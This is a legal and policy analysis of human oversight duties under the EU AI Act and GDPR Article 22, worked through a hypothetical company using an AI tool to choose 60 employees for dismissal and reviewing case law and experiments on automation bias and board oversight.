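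An ordinary private employer does not have to do any of this. Article 27 covers public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of the credit and insurance systems in points 5(b) and 5(c) of Annex III. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, healthcare, social services and housing among the areas in which private firms may provide public services. Article 27 does not limit these firms' duty to the systems they use on the public, so if the company with 600 employees ran a private hospital, it would seem to need an assessment for its dismissal tool.

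The Omnibus reduced the paperwork by letting a deployer refer to, or copy relevant parts from, a GDPR data protection impact assessment that already covers some of the same points. The furniture manufacturer may well need a GDPR assessment anyway because it uses software to evaluate its whole workforce, and Article 26(9) requires it to use the vendor's information in that assessment. It could also face wider duties in some countries. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, an article about public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard and that national authorities may require more rigorous scrutiny.

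Article 86 gives a right to the people affected. Someone can ask the deployer for an explanation if four conditions are met:

1. The deployer took a decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output.
2. The system is on the Annex III list, outside the critical infrastructure entry.
3. The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
4. The person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

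A dismissed employee who suspects discrimination should easily meet these conditions. The company must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A letter that cites only "business needs" would not be enough. The company would have to explain that the tool had placed the employee among the lowest 60, how a reviewer assessed that result, and why the board accepted it. After a two-minute board discussion, the company may have nothing to say about the main elements of the decision.

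The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR has its own rules on information about fully automated decisions, so Article 86 is likely to matter most in cases like this one, where people formally decide but rely on a score.

The right's start date is slightly unclear. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the classification rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027, and a company could argue that no personnel tool is legally high-risk until then. The company might also be able to rely on the transitional exemption. An employee dismissed today would probably have more success with a request under the GDPR.

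### Fines

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that breaches its own duties, which include making the system comply with Article 14. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

The Omnibus extended that milder rule to small mid-caps, which are companies too large to count as small or medium-sized but that have fewer than 750 employees and meet a financial threshold. The company in the example could be one of them. If so, with a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine would be €3 million instead of the €15 million possible under the original Act.

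These are upper limits. In setting a fine, authorities consider how many people the breach affected and how much damage they suffered, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, and what technical and organisational measures it had taken. A company that trained its overseers and kept records of their work would be in a much better position than one that could produce only board minutes. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

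Article 99(4), which sets the €15 million maximum, does not mention Article 27 or Article 86, but both are still mandatory. Member states must lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act, so the consequences of refusing an explanation will depend on national law. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, and among 60 dismissed employees, at least one is fairly likely to do so.

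### Official guidance and standards

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published the most detailed official advice on Article 14 so far, a guide to human oversight that grew out of a pilot scheme with companies. The guide is not binding and predates the Omnibus, but most of it still holds because the Omnibus did not change Article 14.

AESIA distinguishes between two ways of involving people in individual decisions. With a human in the loop, a person validates each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the result afterwards. AESIA generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many cases, because damage to people's rights can be hard to undo. In one of its two worked examples, a system proposes how much public aid to give poor families, and an official reviews each proposal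 and sets the final amount.

This goes further than the text of the Act, and a lender with a million applications a year might reasonably object to it. It seems right for the dismissals, because there are only 60 of them, none has to be decided within seconds, and a successful lawsuit two years later would not fully repair the harm.

AESIA also proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether users notice. The vendor provides the feature, and the customer uses it for testing and training. AESIA would confine it to test environments, since planted errors in live use could lead to real ones. In the example, the vendor could supply 40 fictional employee files, five of them with scores that contradict the appraisals. A reviewer who accepted all 40 would need more training before seeing a real list.

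Another recommendation is to record both what the system proposed and what the responsible person did. The Act's rules on logs do not clearly require a record of the person's action, but without one a company can't easily find out how often its overseers disagree with the tool, or explain a decision to the person it affects.

AESIA's list of suggested documents is less convincing. It has 32 entries, and AESIA expects the deployer to write requirements for the system's risk management, data, transparency, accuracy and other areas. This suits a public body that commissions custom software. A company that buys a finished product would get more from two other documents on the list, one explaining how much autonomy the system has and the other setting out the oversight procedure.

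The European standard on human oversight is still a draft. AESIA refers to prEN 18229-1, which was at that time meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. Part 1 now covers only logging, and human oversight has moved to part 3 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN, the German standards body, published the draft of part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

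DIN says part 3 provides terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It will therefore help the vendor more than the company. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a system that follows it is presumed to conform with the requirements the standard covers. That presumption applies to the system, so it would not show that the company had chosen competent overseers or given them enough time. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on oversight, and its comment period closed in February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

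Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and on deployers' duties under Article 26. The Commission planned to develop both sets during 2026, according to a list reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Neither appears to have been published as of early December. The draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with classification, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. A company preparing for December 2027 has to work from the Act, the vendor's instructions and national advice such as AESIA's, and should expect to revise its procedures.

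### A dismissal process that would comply

The company can keep the tool and its current board. It mainly has to move the scrutiny to before the meeting and assign it to people who can do it properly. The table shows how the tasks would be divided.

| Stage | Vendor | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Designs the oversight features, writes the instructions and has the tool's conformity assessed | Reads the instructions and checks that it can follow them |
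| Before first use | Supplies accuracy figures, training material and test cases | Informs all 600 employees and their representatives, checks the appraisal data, and assigns and trains overseers |
| Review of the scores | Provides explanations, margins of error and a way to override results | Examines individual cases and records the reasons for each outcome |
| Board meeting | Has no particular task | Gives the directors the overseers' findings along with the list |
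| Afterwards | Investigates reported problems and corrects the tool | Keeps the logs, monitors results, reports problems, suspends use if necessary and answers requests for explanations |

Some of this is good practice rather than a clear legal duty. The Act does not mention test cases with planted errors, for example, or require written reasons for each employee. But both would help the company show that its oversight was effective.

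Suppose it assigns three trained reviewers from different departments, none of whom wrote the appraisals. They examine the 60 people on the list and the 30 just above the cut-off, because the tool ranks people against one another. If the reviewers remove seven names and management still wants 60 dismissals, seven others will take their place, and those people deserve the same scrutiny. At half an hour a case, the 90 reviews take 45 hours, or about two working days for each reviewer. That time costs little compared with 60 redundancy payments or a fine.

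For each person, a reviewer reads the appraisals and notes a provisional view, then looks at the score and what lowered it. The reviewer checks for missing data, long absences and unusual jobs that the tool may handle badly. Before finishing, the three compare results by sex, age, disability and working hours, as far as data protection law allows, because reviewing files one at a time can miss a pattern across the whole workforce. They have the authority to stop the exercise if they find a pattern that the vendor cannot explain.

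The board can then keep its two-hour meeting. The directors might spend 40 minutes on the method and the overall results, and ten minutes on each of the eight cases where the reviewers disagreed, instead of two minutes on each of the 60 cases. They need to be free to reject the list or postpone the vote, so management should not schedule the dismissal notices for the following morning.

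## Whether the board is the overseer, the decision-maker or both

In the dismissal process that would comply with the Act, three reviewers oversee the tool by examining its scores, and the board then decides by vote who loses their job. The board also has a third role, governing the company's use of AI. The directors, or managers who answer to them, bought the tool, set the rules for using it and chose the reviewers.

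Commentary often merges the roles of overseer and decision-maker. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, describes the person the Act requires as a "human in the loop" with competence, training and authority. Those three qualities come from Article 26(2), which is about overseers, but "in the loop" usually describes someone who takes part in a decision. A company that confuses the two roles may believe it has an overseer because its board voted on the decision.

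### In the loop and on the loop

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions without them, but they can prevent, change or override a decision, or stop the process.

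A person whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop, however routine the sign-off is. If the personnel software cannot send dismissal notices until the board has voted, the directors are in the loop even if they vote without reading the list. Changing one setting may be enough to make the software send the notices after 48 hours unless the board objects. The directors are then on the loop, and if they do nothing, 60 people are dismissed.

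The answer also depends on the process. The tool scores all 600 employees without the reviewers, but they can override a score afterwards, so they are on the loop for the scoring. Every dismissal requires the board's vote, so the directors are in the loop for the dismissals. If the company's rules also require the reviewers to clear each name before it reaches the board, they are in the loop for the dismissals too.

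Baum and Laux think Article 14 asks for someone on the loop. They define an overseer as a person who is systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene, in order to reduce its risks substantially. They do not set out to interpret the Act's terms, but the wording of Article 14 mostly supports them. A power to interrupt a system makes sense only if the system can run without the person who holds it.

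Krzysztof Wojdyło of the Polish law firm Wardyński & Partners reaches a similar conclusion in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*. He thinks the Act imposes no general duty to put a person in the loop and requires it only in special cases, such as remote biometric identification, although a provider may conclude that its system's risks can't be controlled without it.

A vote therefore puts the directors in the loop without making them overseers, because nobody has prepared them to recognise a faulty score.

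Spain's AESIA recommends a human in the loop for most high-risk uses, which seems to contradict this, but the disagreement is partly about words. In one of Wojdyło's examples, software watches thousands of students during an exam, and a person reviews each proposed exclusion before it takes effect. He calls this person "on the loop". Baum and Laux would say "in the loop" if the exclusion could not go ahead without that person's approval. Because the labels vary, a company's written procedure should state what happens if the person does nothing.

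### Control from a distance

Boards usually control AI less directly, by setting limits in advance and reading reports afterwards. Baum and Laux count both as positions on the loop, but a weekly or quarterly review can only improve later decisions. Limits set in advance count only if someone inspects the results and can revise the limits. A board that bans the use of absence data and checks the effects every quarter is exercising this kind of control, whereas a board that never returns to the subject after the ban has only made a design choice.

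The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines call a similar arrangement "human in command". Wojdyło's article in *In Principle* describes a system that decides on pay rises while the person in command checks only that the overall results respect some level of parity. He thinks this could satisfy the requirement that someone can stop the system. But if the system's outputs are irreversible, this check cannot satisfy the requirement that someone can decide against using the system in a particular case, because nobody would notice that case in time.

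A quarterly report to the board would be a poor substitute for reviewing the cases before anyone is dismissed, even though a court may later order reinstatement.

### Who may be an overseer

The Act leaves some doubt about whether deployers must oversee their systems at all. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible. Article 26(2), read literally, might specify only who should oversee a system if the deployer chooses to have it overseen. Wojdyło calls this an essential defect in the Act but rejects the literal reading. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures, and Article 27 requires some deployers to explain how they implement those measures. Wojdyło is surely right, because otherwise providers would have to build controls that no deployer had to use.

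A deployer can be a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", according to the definition quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. But Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to "natural persons". The legislators mentioned bodies where they wanted to include them. Overseers are also expected under Article 14 to understand the system and remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and a board has no understanding or awareness apart from that of its members.

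A board as a body cannot be the overseer under Article 26(2). A minute recording that "the board oversees the ranking tool" would not satisfy that provision, though a minute naming a qualified director might.

The Act's wording allows the company to assign oversight to all nine of its directors by name, since they are natural persons, provided each is qualified. But boards normally decide by majority, and a director who needs four colleagues to agree before stopping a faulty tool lacks the necessary authority. If each director can stop the tool alone, the company has nine individual overseers, but the board as such is still not an overseer. No court has ruled on this, since the duty does not yet apply.

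Software cannot be the overseer either. In Wojdyło's view, it may help by flagging unusual results, as long as a person stays aware of what the system is doing.

The Act does not require overseers to be employees. McClune writes that some companies have brought back senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These contractors may know the work better than anyone still at the company, but they may hesitate to stop a tool that management likes if management can easily dismiss them. A company should also check that its overseers do the work themselves. McClune cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

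### How free the company is to organise oversight

Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it implements the oversight measures indicated by the provider. The company can therefore choose which department handles oversight, how many reviewers it has, how senior they are and what hours they work. It can also use contractors, or have one team oversee several tools.

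Wojdyło reads this as letting the company choose how to carry out oversight but not letting it abandon oversight. If the vendor's instructions require a trained person to examine every case, the company can decide who does so, within the limits of Article 26(2), but it cannot examine only one case in ten.

Article 26(3) also leaves the deployer's other legal obligations intact. If the instructions require only spot checks of the scores, the AI Act may allow the company to do no more than that, but data protection law can still require a person to consider every dismissal.

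### Can a director oversee the tool?

An individual director can be an overseer if they are qualified. A director might, for example, be a non-executive who used to run a bank, sits on three boards and spends 25 days a year on this company.

Competence is the first difficulty. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has published a guide to human involvement in automated decisions. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), includes questions that a company could ask the former banker, such as whether they have a basic knowledge of statistics, know which factors the algorithm uses, and could make the decision without it. A capable director could learn enough to answer yes, but the board's annual AI seminar would probably not be enough.

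The seminar may well satisfy the Act's separate duty on AI literacy, because the amended Article 4 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4 AI Act AI literacy*) does not require a company to guarantee any individual's level of AI literacy. Article 26(2) is stricter because it requires the person assigned to oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence.

Whether a non-executive has time to oversee a tool depends on the tool. In the dismissal round, each of the three reviewers spends about 15 hours on the cases, which a non-executive could perhaps manage once. But a recruitment tool that scores applicants every day needs someone to monitor it between board meetings.

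Independence is also a problem, because a director who clears the scores and later votes on the list is partly judging their own work. German law bars a public company from transferring management tasks to its supervisory board, so members of that board should not run the oversight of a staff-ranking tool.

For a few tools, though, a non-executive may be the best overseer. If a remuneration committee uses AI to score executives and propose their bonuses, the personnel staff who might otherwise oversee the system report to the people it scores. The same applies to a tool that ranks internal candidates for chief executive. A non-executive working with an outside statistician would be better placed to challenge the results. The Dutch authority suggests a similar "team-in-the-loop" when no single person understands both the decision and the algorithm.

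An executive director has more time and knows the company better, but may have a conflict of interest. The personnel director, for example, might have chosen the tool and promised the board 60 dismissals. The Act does not forbid such a person from overseeing the tool. Article 14 emphasises automation bias in systems that advise people, which suggests that the legislators expected some overseers to use the outputs themselves.

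Baum and Laux also accept that one person may hold both roles, but warn of conflicts and bias. They suggest adding a separate overseer to check overall patterns or compliance. They also suggest designing the system to show where the first person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. In the example, the personnel director could review individual cases while someone in internal audit compares the results across departments.

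### Can a junior overseer overrule the board's favourite tool?

The person who understands the tool best may be a junior analyst in the personnel department. Suppose that, a week before the board meets, this analyst finds that the tool undervalues part-time staff. The board has already spent €2 million on the software, and the chair has praised it in the annual report.

Article 26(2) requires the analyst to have the "necessary authority". IAPP observes that companies often assume an organisational chart satisfies this requirement. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the analyst can halt the tool without asking permission.

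The Dutch guide gives an example of authority that fails in practice. A manager gets an alert from a monitoring algorithm that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but has never been told how to change it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns that people may not dare to contradict an algorithm in a company that is strongly hierarchical or punishes mistakes harshly.

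The analyst needs authority to withdraw a faulty score or suspend the tool at once, but not authority over the dismissals. The Act does not give overseers the final decision. The board can still dismiss an employee whose score has been withdrawn if it has other lawful grounds and examines them without the score. It can also resume using the tool if it concludes, after hearing the analyst and perhaps a specialist, that the tool was sound.

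However, the board cannot set aside the company's duty to suspend a tool that may endanger fundamental rights. And if the board switches the tool back on every time the analyst stops it, without looking into why, the analyst has no real authority.

The GDPR protects data protection officers much better than the AI Act protects overseers. An employer may not tell data protection officers how to perform their tasks or penalise them for performing them, and they report directly to the highest level of management. The AI Act contains no such rules, so a company has to create the protection itself. In a written mandate, it could let the analyst suspend the tool immediately, give them direct access to a named non-executive, and promise that nobody will penalise them for an honest mistake. Acting as that contact may be a better use of a non-executive's time than reading appraisals.

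### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It concerns the decision rather than the system, and a dismissal has legal effects.

This rule already applies and covers more software than the AI Act does. A spreadsheet that adds up employees' points for attendance and qualifications is outside the Act, but it processes personal data automatically, so dismissing people solely on its result could breach Article 22. The AI Act's transitional exemption for older systems does not extend to Article 22.

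Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

None of these is likely to help the company with 60 jobs to cut. Automation is hardly necessary when people could compare 600 employees, if more slowly. Employees who fear for their jobs are poorly placed to consent freely, and the company would need to find a law that authorises automated dismissals. Even where the contract or consent exception applies, the employee can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data, which a tool may be using if it factors in sick leave.

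Baum and Laux argue that, as worded, the test under Article 22 of the GDPR is only whether a human was present in the decision, so someone who approves everything might be enough. The test under Article 14 of the AI Act is whether the person was effective as an overseer. The gap is smaller in practice because, under European data protection guidelines quoted by the Dutch authority, a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

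An overseer who monitors error rates and can stop the tool may satisfy the AI Act for some systems without considering any individual case, but Article 22 of the GDPR requires real human involvement in each decision with a significant effect. For the dismissals, the company needs someone who monitors the tool and can stop it, and someone who is properly involved in deciding each employee's case.

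### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and supplies them to banks and other businesses. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

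The Court of Justice held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Its reasoning had three steps:

1. "Decision" is a broad term and can include the result of a calculation.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling.
3. The score significantly affected the applicant. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played a "determining role".

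The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could not use the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions against SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not have that information. The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so the article applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

### What SCHUFA means for a board

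If the board approves all 60 names without anyone having examined a file, a dismissed employee could argue that the score was the real decision because the board simply followed it, as the banks followed SCHUFA's score. The employee could also argue that the vote was a token gesture, which would make the process solely automated.

The facts differ from SCHUFA in one respect. SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations, and the Court stressed the risk of a gap between them. Here the personnel department and the board belong to the same company, which is responsible for both the score and the vote. The first argument, about the gap, is therefore less necessary, but this hardly helps the company because the second argument does not depend on a gap. The company would have to say what the directors contributed, and nine raised hands are weak evidence that humans made the decision. The company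 would probably breach Article 22.

The answer is less clear if the directors discuss the list for hours, reject three names and accept 57. "Draws strongly" could be read to cover them too. But Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, a law-firm commentary, concludes that Article 22 does not apply if a person makes the final decision after real reflection rather than "pretended" involvement. This is probably the better view, because "solely" would otherwise mean very little. The Court set no percentage above which reliance becomes excessive. A company that follows the tool in 57 of 60 cases should be able to show why it agreed each time.

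SCHUFA may matter more when a board relies on an outside firm. An executive search firm might use AI to rank 200 candidates and send the board the top five. Even if the board interviews those five carefully, its interviews don't give the other 195 any human review. If nobody at the search firm looked at them either, software alone may have rejected them. The GDPR's recitals give "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 covers. The board should ask how the firm handled the candidates it left out.

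### Later rulings and guidance

Even before SCHUFA, courts had begun to examine whether human involvement was more than a formality. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers' accounts. The case resembles the board's situation because the drivers lost their work and the company said that people had been involved.

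In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A board that lets the ranking decide would therefore also have to explain the ranking to each person it dismissed. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) draws on *SCHUFA* and national case law to argue that explainable AI is essential for meeting these transparency obligations.

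Regulators have started to enforce SCHUFA too. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a September 2025 decision by Austria's data protection authority. The authority prohibited KSV1870, a credit agency, from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent. Hamburg's authority also applied the principles of SCHUFA in a 2025 decision. Both cases concerned credit and finance, so it is still uncertain how strictly regulators will treat a board's vote on dismissals.

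The Dutch guide is the most practical source on what human involvement should look like. The authority published the final version in July 2025 after a consultation, and Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) summarises its message as that human intervention should serve a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic. Several points in the consultation draft apply directly to boards:

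- **Information the algorithm lacks.** An algorithm flags a warehouse worker who clocked in late, and a person sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. Directors who see only names and scores cannot make this kind of correction.
- **Confidence in a number.** A director may come out of an interview convinced that a candidate cannot lead, then doubt that judgement because an algorithm gave the candidate 9 for leadership. The director's reasons are harder to state than the score, but that does not make them worse.
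- **Pressure from the organisation.** In one example, an intermediary tells its claims assessors not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. A board that insists on exactly 60 dismissals puts similar pressure on its reviewers.
- **Routine.** Companies can mix in cases that the algorithm did not select, or have people decide some cases before they see its output.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum time per case, but considers human involvement less meaningful the less time people have. It also considers checking the finished output less meaningful than being involved earlier, although a thorough analysis before the final decision can still be enough.

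People other than the directors can provide the meaningful involvement. If trained reviewers examine each employee's case and their conclusions determine who is on the list, the dismissals are not solely automated, even if the board then approves the list quickly. The reviewers' work would add little meaningful involvement if the board received the tool's original 60 names and nobody read the reviewers' objections in the appendix.

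These rules could still change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 on their position for negotiations on amending the GDPR. Companies should check the wording of Article 22 before they settle their procedures for 2027.

### The three roles compared

One director can hold all three roles, but each role has its own legal source, and a director can fail in one without failing in the others. The example in the table is the dismissal round.

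| Role | Who holds it | Legal source | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding with AI advice | The board, or whoever has the power to decide under company law and the company's own rules | Company law, and Article 22 of the GDPR for decisions with significant effects on individuals | The directors approve 60 names, and nobody has considered any of the employees individually |
| Overseeing the AI system | Qualified natural persons to whom the company assigns the task, who may include a director | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, for high-risk systems only | The analyst notices that the tool undervalues part-time staff but cannot suspend it |
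| Governing the company's use of AI | The board as a body, with management carrying out its policy | Company law, and for financial firms also rules such as MiFID II and DORA | The board does not know that the personnel department uses the tool, or has given overseers no way to report problems |

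## Whether people can oversee AI effectively

The dismissal process that would comply with the Act relies on three reviewers to find wrong scores, just as Article 14 relies on overseers to find errors. But many experiments suggest that people are bad at catching a machine's mistakes, and some researchers think that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good.

### The sceptical argument

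The sceptics' case has four steps:

1. Human oversight protects people only if the overseer notices an error, can judge that it is one, and dares to override the system.
2. Overseers often fail at one or more of these.
3. A system with an overseer is therefore often little safer than the same system without one.
4. Lawmakers and firms nevertheless treat the overseer as a safeguard, so they accept systems they would otherwise reject, and they blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

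In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that a person keep discretion over the outcome, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that policymakers who call for oversight often invoke rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight advances them. The article is about government algorithms, but Green notes that much of the analysis also applies elsewhere.

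Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) restate the argument in *Humanwashing*, now that "human in the loop" has become a selling point. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system sound safe by mentioning a person without disclosing what that person can do. They also object to the loop metaphor. In an engineer's control loop, a person receives information and sends instructions back to the machine. When a colleague keeps someone "in the loop", that person only receives information and normally isn't expected to act. A company that tells its staff "the board is in the loop" could mean that the board gives instructions or only that it is kept informed.

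*Humanwashing* is a short conceptual paper with no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence comes from Green, so the argument still depends on the experiments behind its second step.

### Noticing and judging errors

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

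| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These people had the mammogram in front of them and knew how to read it. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The percentages do not apply directly to hospitals, because the product was not real and few hospitals would buy one that is wrong 30% of the time.

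*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a second medical study, a randomised crossover trial by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for ruptures of a knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of errors, not of all diagnoses, and it does not show that the AI made the clinicians worse. For example, if a group makes 30 errors alone and 20 with AI, and nine of those 20 happen because it trusted the AI too much, automation bias causes 45% of the errors made with AI even though the AI reduced the total.

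Police officers have shown the same weakness outside the laboratory. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

In some of the studies that Green reviews, explanations did not improve people's use of an algorithm's predictions, and sometimes made people trust wrong predictions more. In another, people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its errors. These findings are discouraging because Article 14 assumes to some extent that explanations help, since it requires that overseers be able to understand the system and interpret its output.

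Green thinks oversight is hard partly because of the task itself. An organisation usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to check it. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

This is a serious problem for tasks such as reading scans, where the person and the machine work from the same image. It is less serious when the overseer has information that the system lacks. A reviewer who learns that an employee's output fell because of parental leave can see that the score is wrong without being better than the tool at statistics. Green also mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

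### Overriding the right outputs

The experiment closest to the dismissal example comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a sum of money to pay back to a lender. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other data, and their predictions favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out both.

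Next, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. The researchers told those with a model which kind it was, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

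Yet the professionals did not defer much to either model. Even when the AI's output clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and as a group they earned no more with it than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnose algorithm aversion, an undue reluctance to follow a machine, instead of automation bias. The combination is worse for an employer than either problem alone, because staff may ignore much of a tool's good advice and still let its biases affect whom they choose.

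Unlike in real oversight, only a few euros were at stake, the participants could not investigate anyone's file, and each saw just 12 pairs. The experiment also did not test comparing the scores of all 600 employees by sex, which would give an analyst a much better chance of finding a biased pattern.

The JRC researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, which gives some evidence on whether overseers dare to object. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether past decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers are a small sample, but their answers fit the Dutch data protection authority's warning about hierarchical companies.

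Being willing to override an AI does not by itself make oversight effective. American judges have full authority to override algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial. They often do, and Green cites evidence that this has inflated detention rates. Judges have also introduced a bias of their own, often treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

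### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which researchers would usually call small.

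*AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a follow-up in which AI agents find the studies and extract their results. It covers 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. Its latest run found that people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations.

These findings are compatible because they use different benchmarks. Suppose a recruiter alone judges 70 of 100 applicants correctly, an AI system alone judges 85 correctly, and the recruiter using the AI judges 80 correctly. Together they do better than the recruiter alone but worse than the AI alone. A company that wants better recruiters would be pleased with this result, while a sceptic about oversight would question what the recruiter adds.

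The 2024 analysis found losses where the AI was better than the people and gains where the people were better. Wilson and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from it, that improving a model may lead to poorer outcomes. This does not follow. If a better model judges 95 applicants correctly and the recruiter with its help judges 88 correctly, the loss compared with using the model alone has grown from five to seven, but fewer applicants receive a wrong decision than before.

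Article 14 aims to reduce risks to people, which is not quite the same as improving average accuracy. A reviewer who makes a few accurate scores worse but stops the tool from penalising everyone who took parental leave might lower average accuracy and still serve that aim. The analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests looking for such reviewers among people who are better than the tool at some part of the task.

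### Executives and boards

Few experiments have studied senior managers. In one, nearly 300 managers and executives looked at recent share prices of the chip-maker Nvidia and forecast what the price would be in a month. Half could then question ChatGPT, and the other half discussed the share with their peers. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, report that the ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. The peer-discussion group became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

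This result is suggestive, but it concerns one share over one month. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply that month, the optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the ChatGPT users also went without a discussion. The increase in confidence is more worrying than the forecasting error, since it does not depend on what the share price did next. A board could reasonably conclude that its directors should discuss a target before they read the AI system's assessment of it, and again afterwards.

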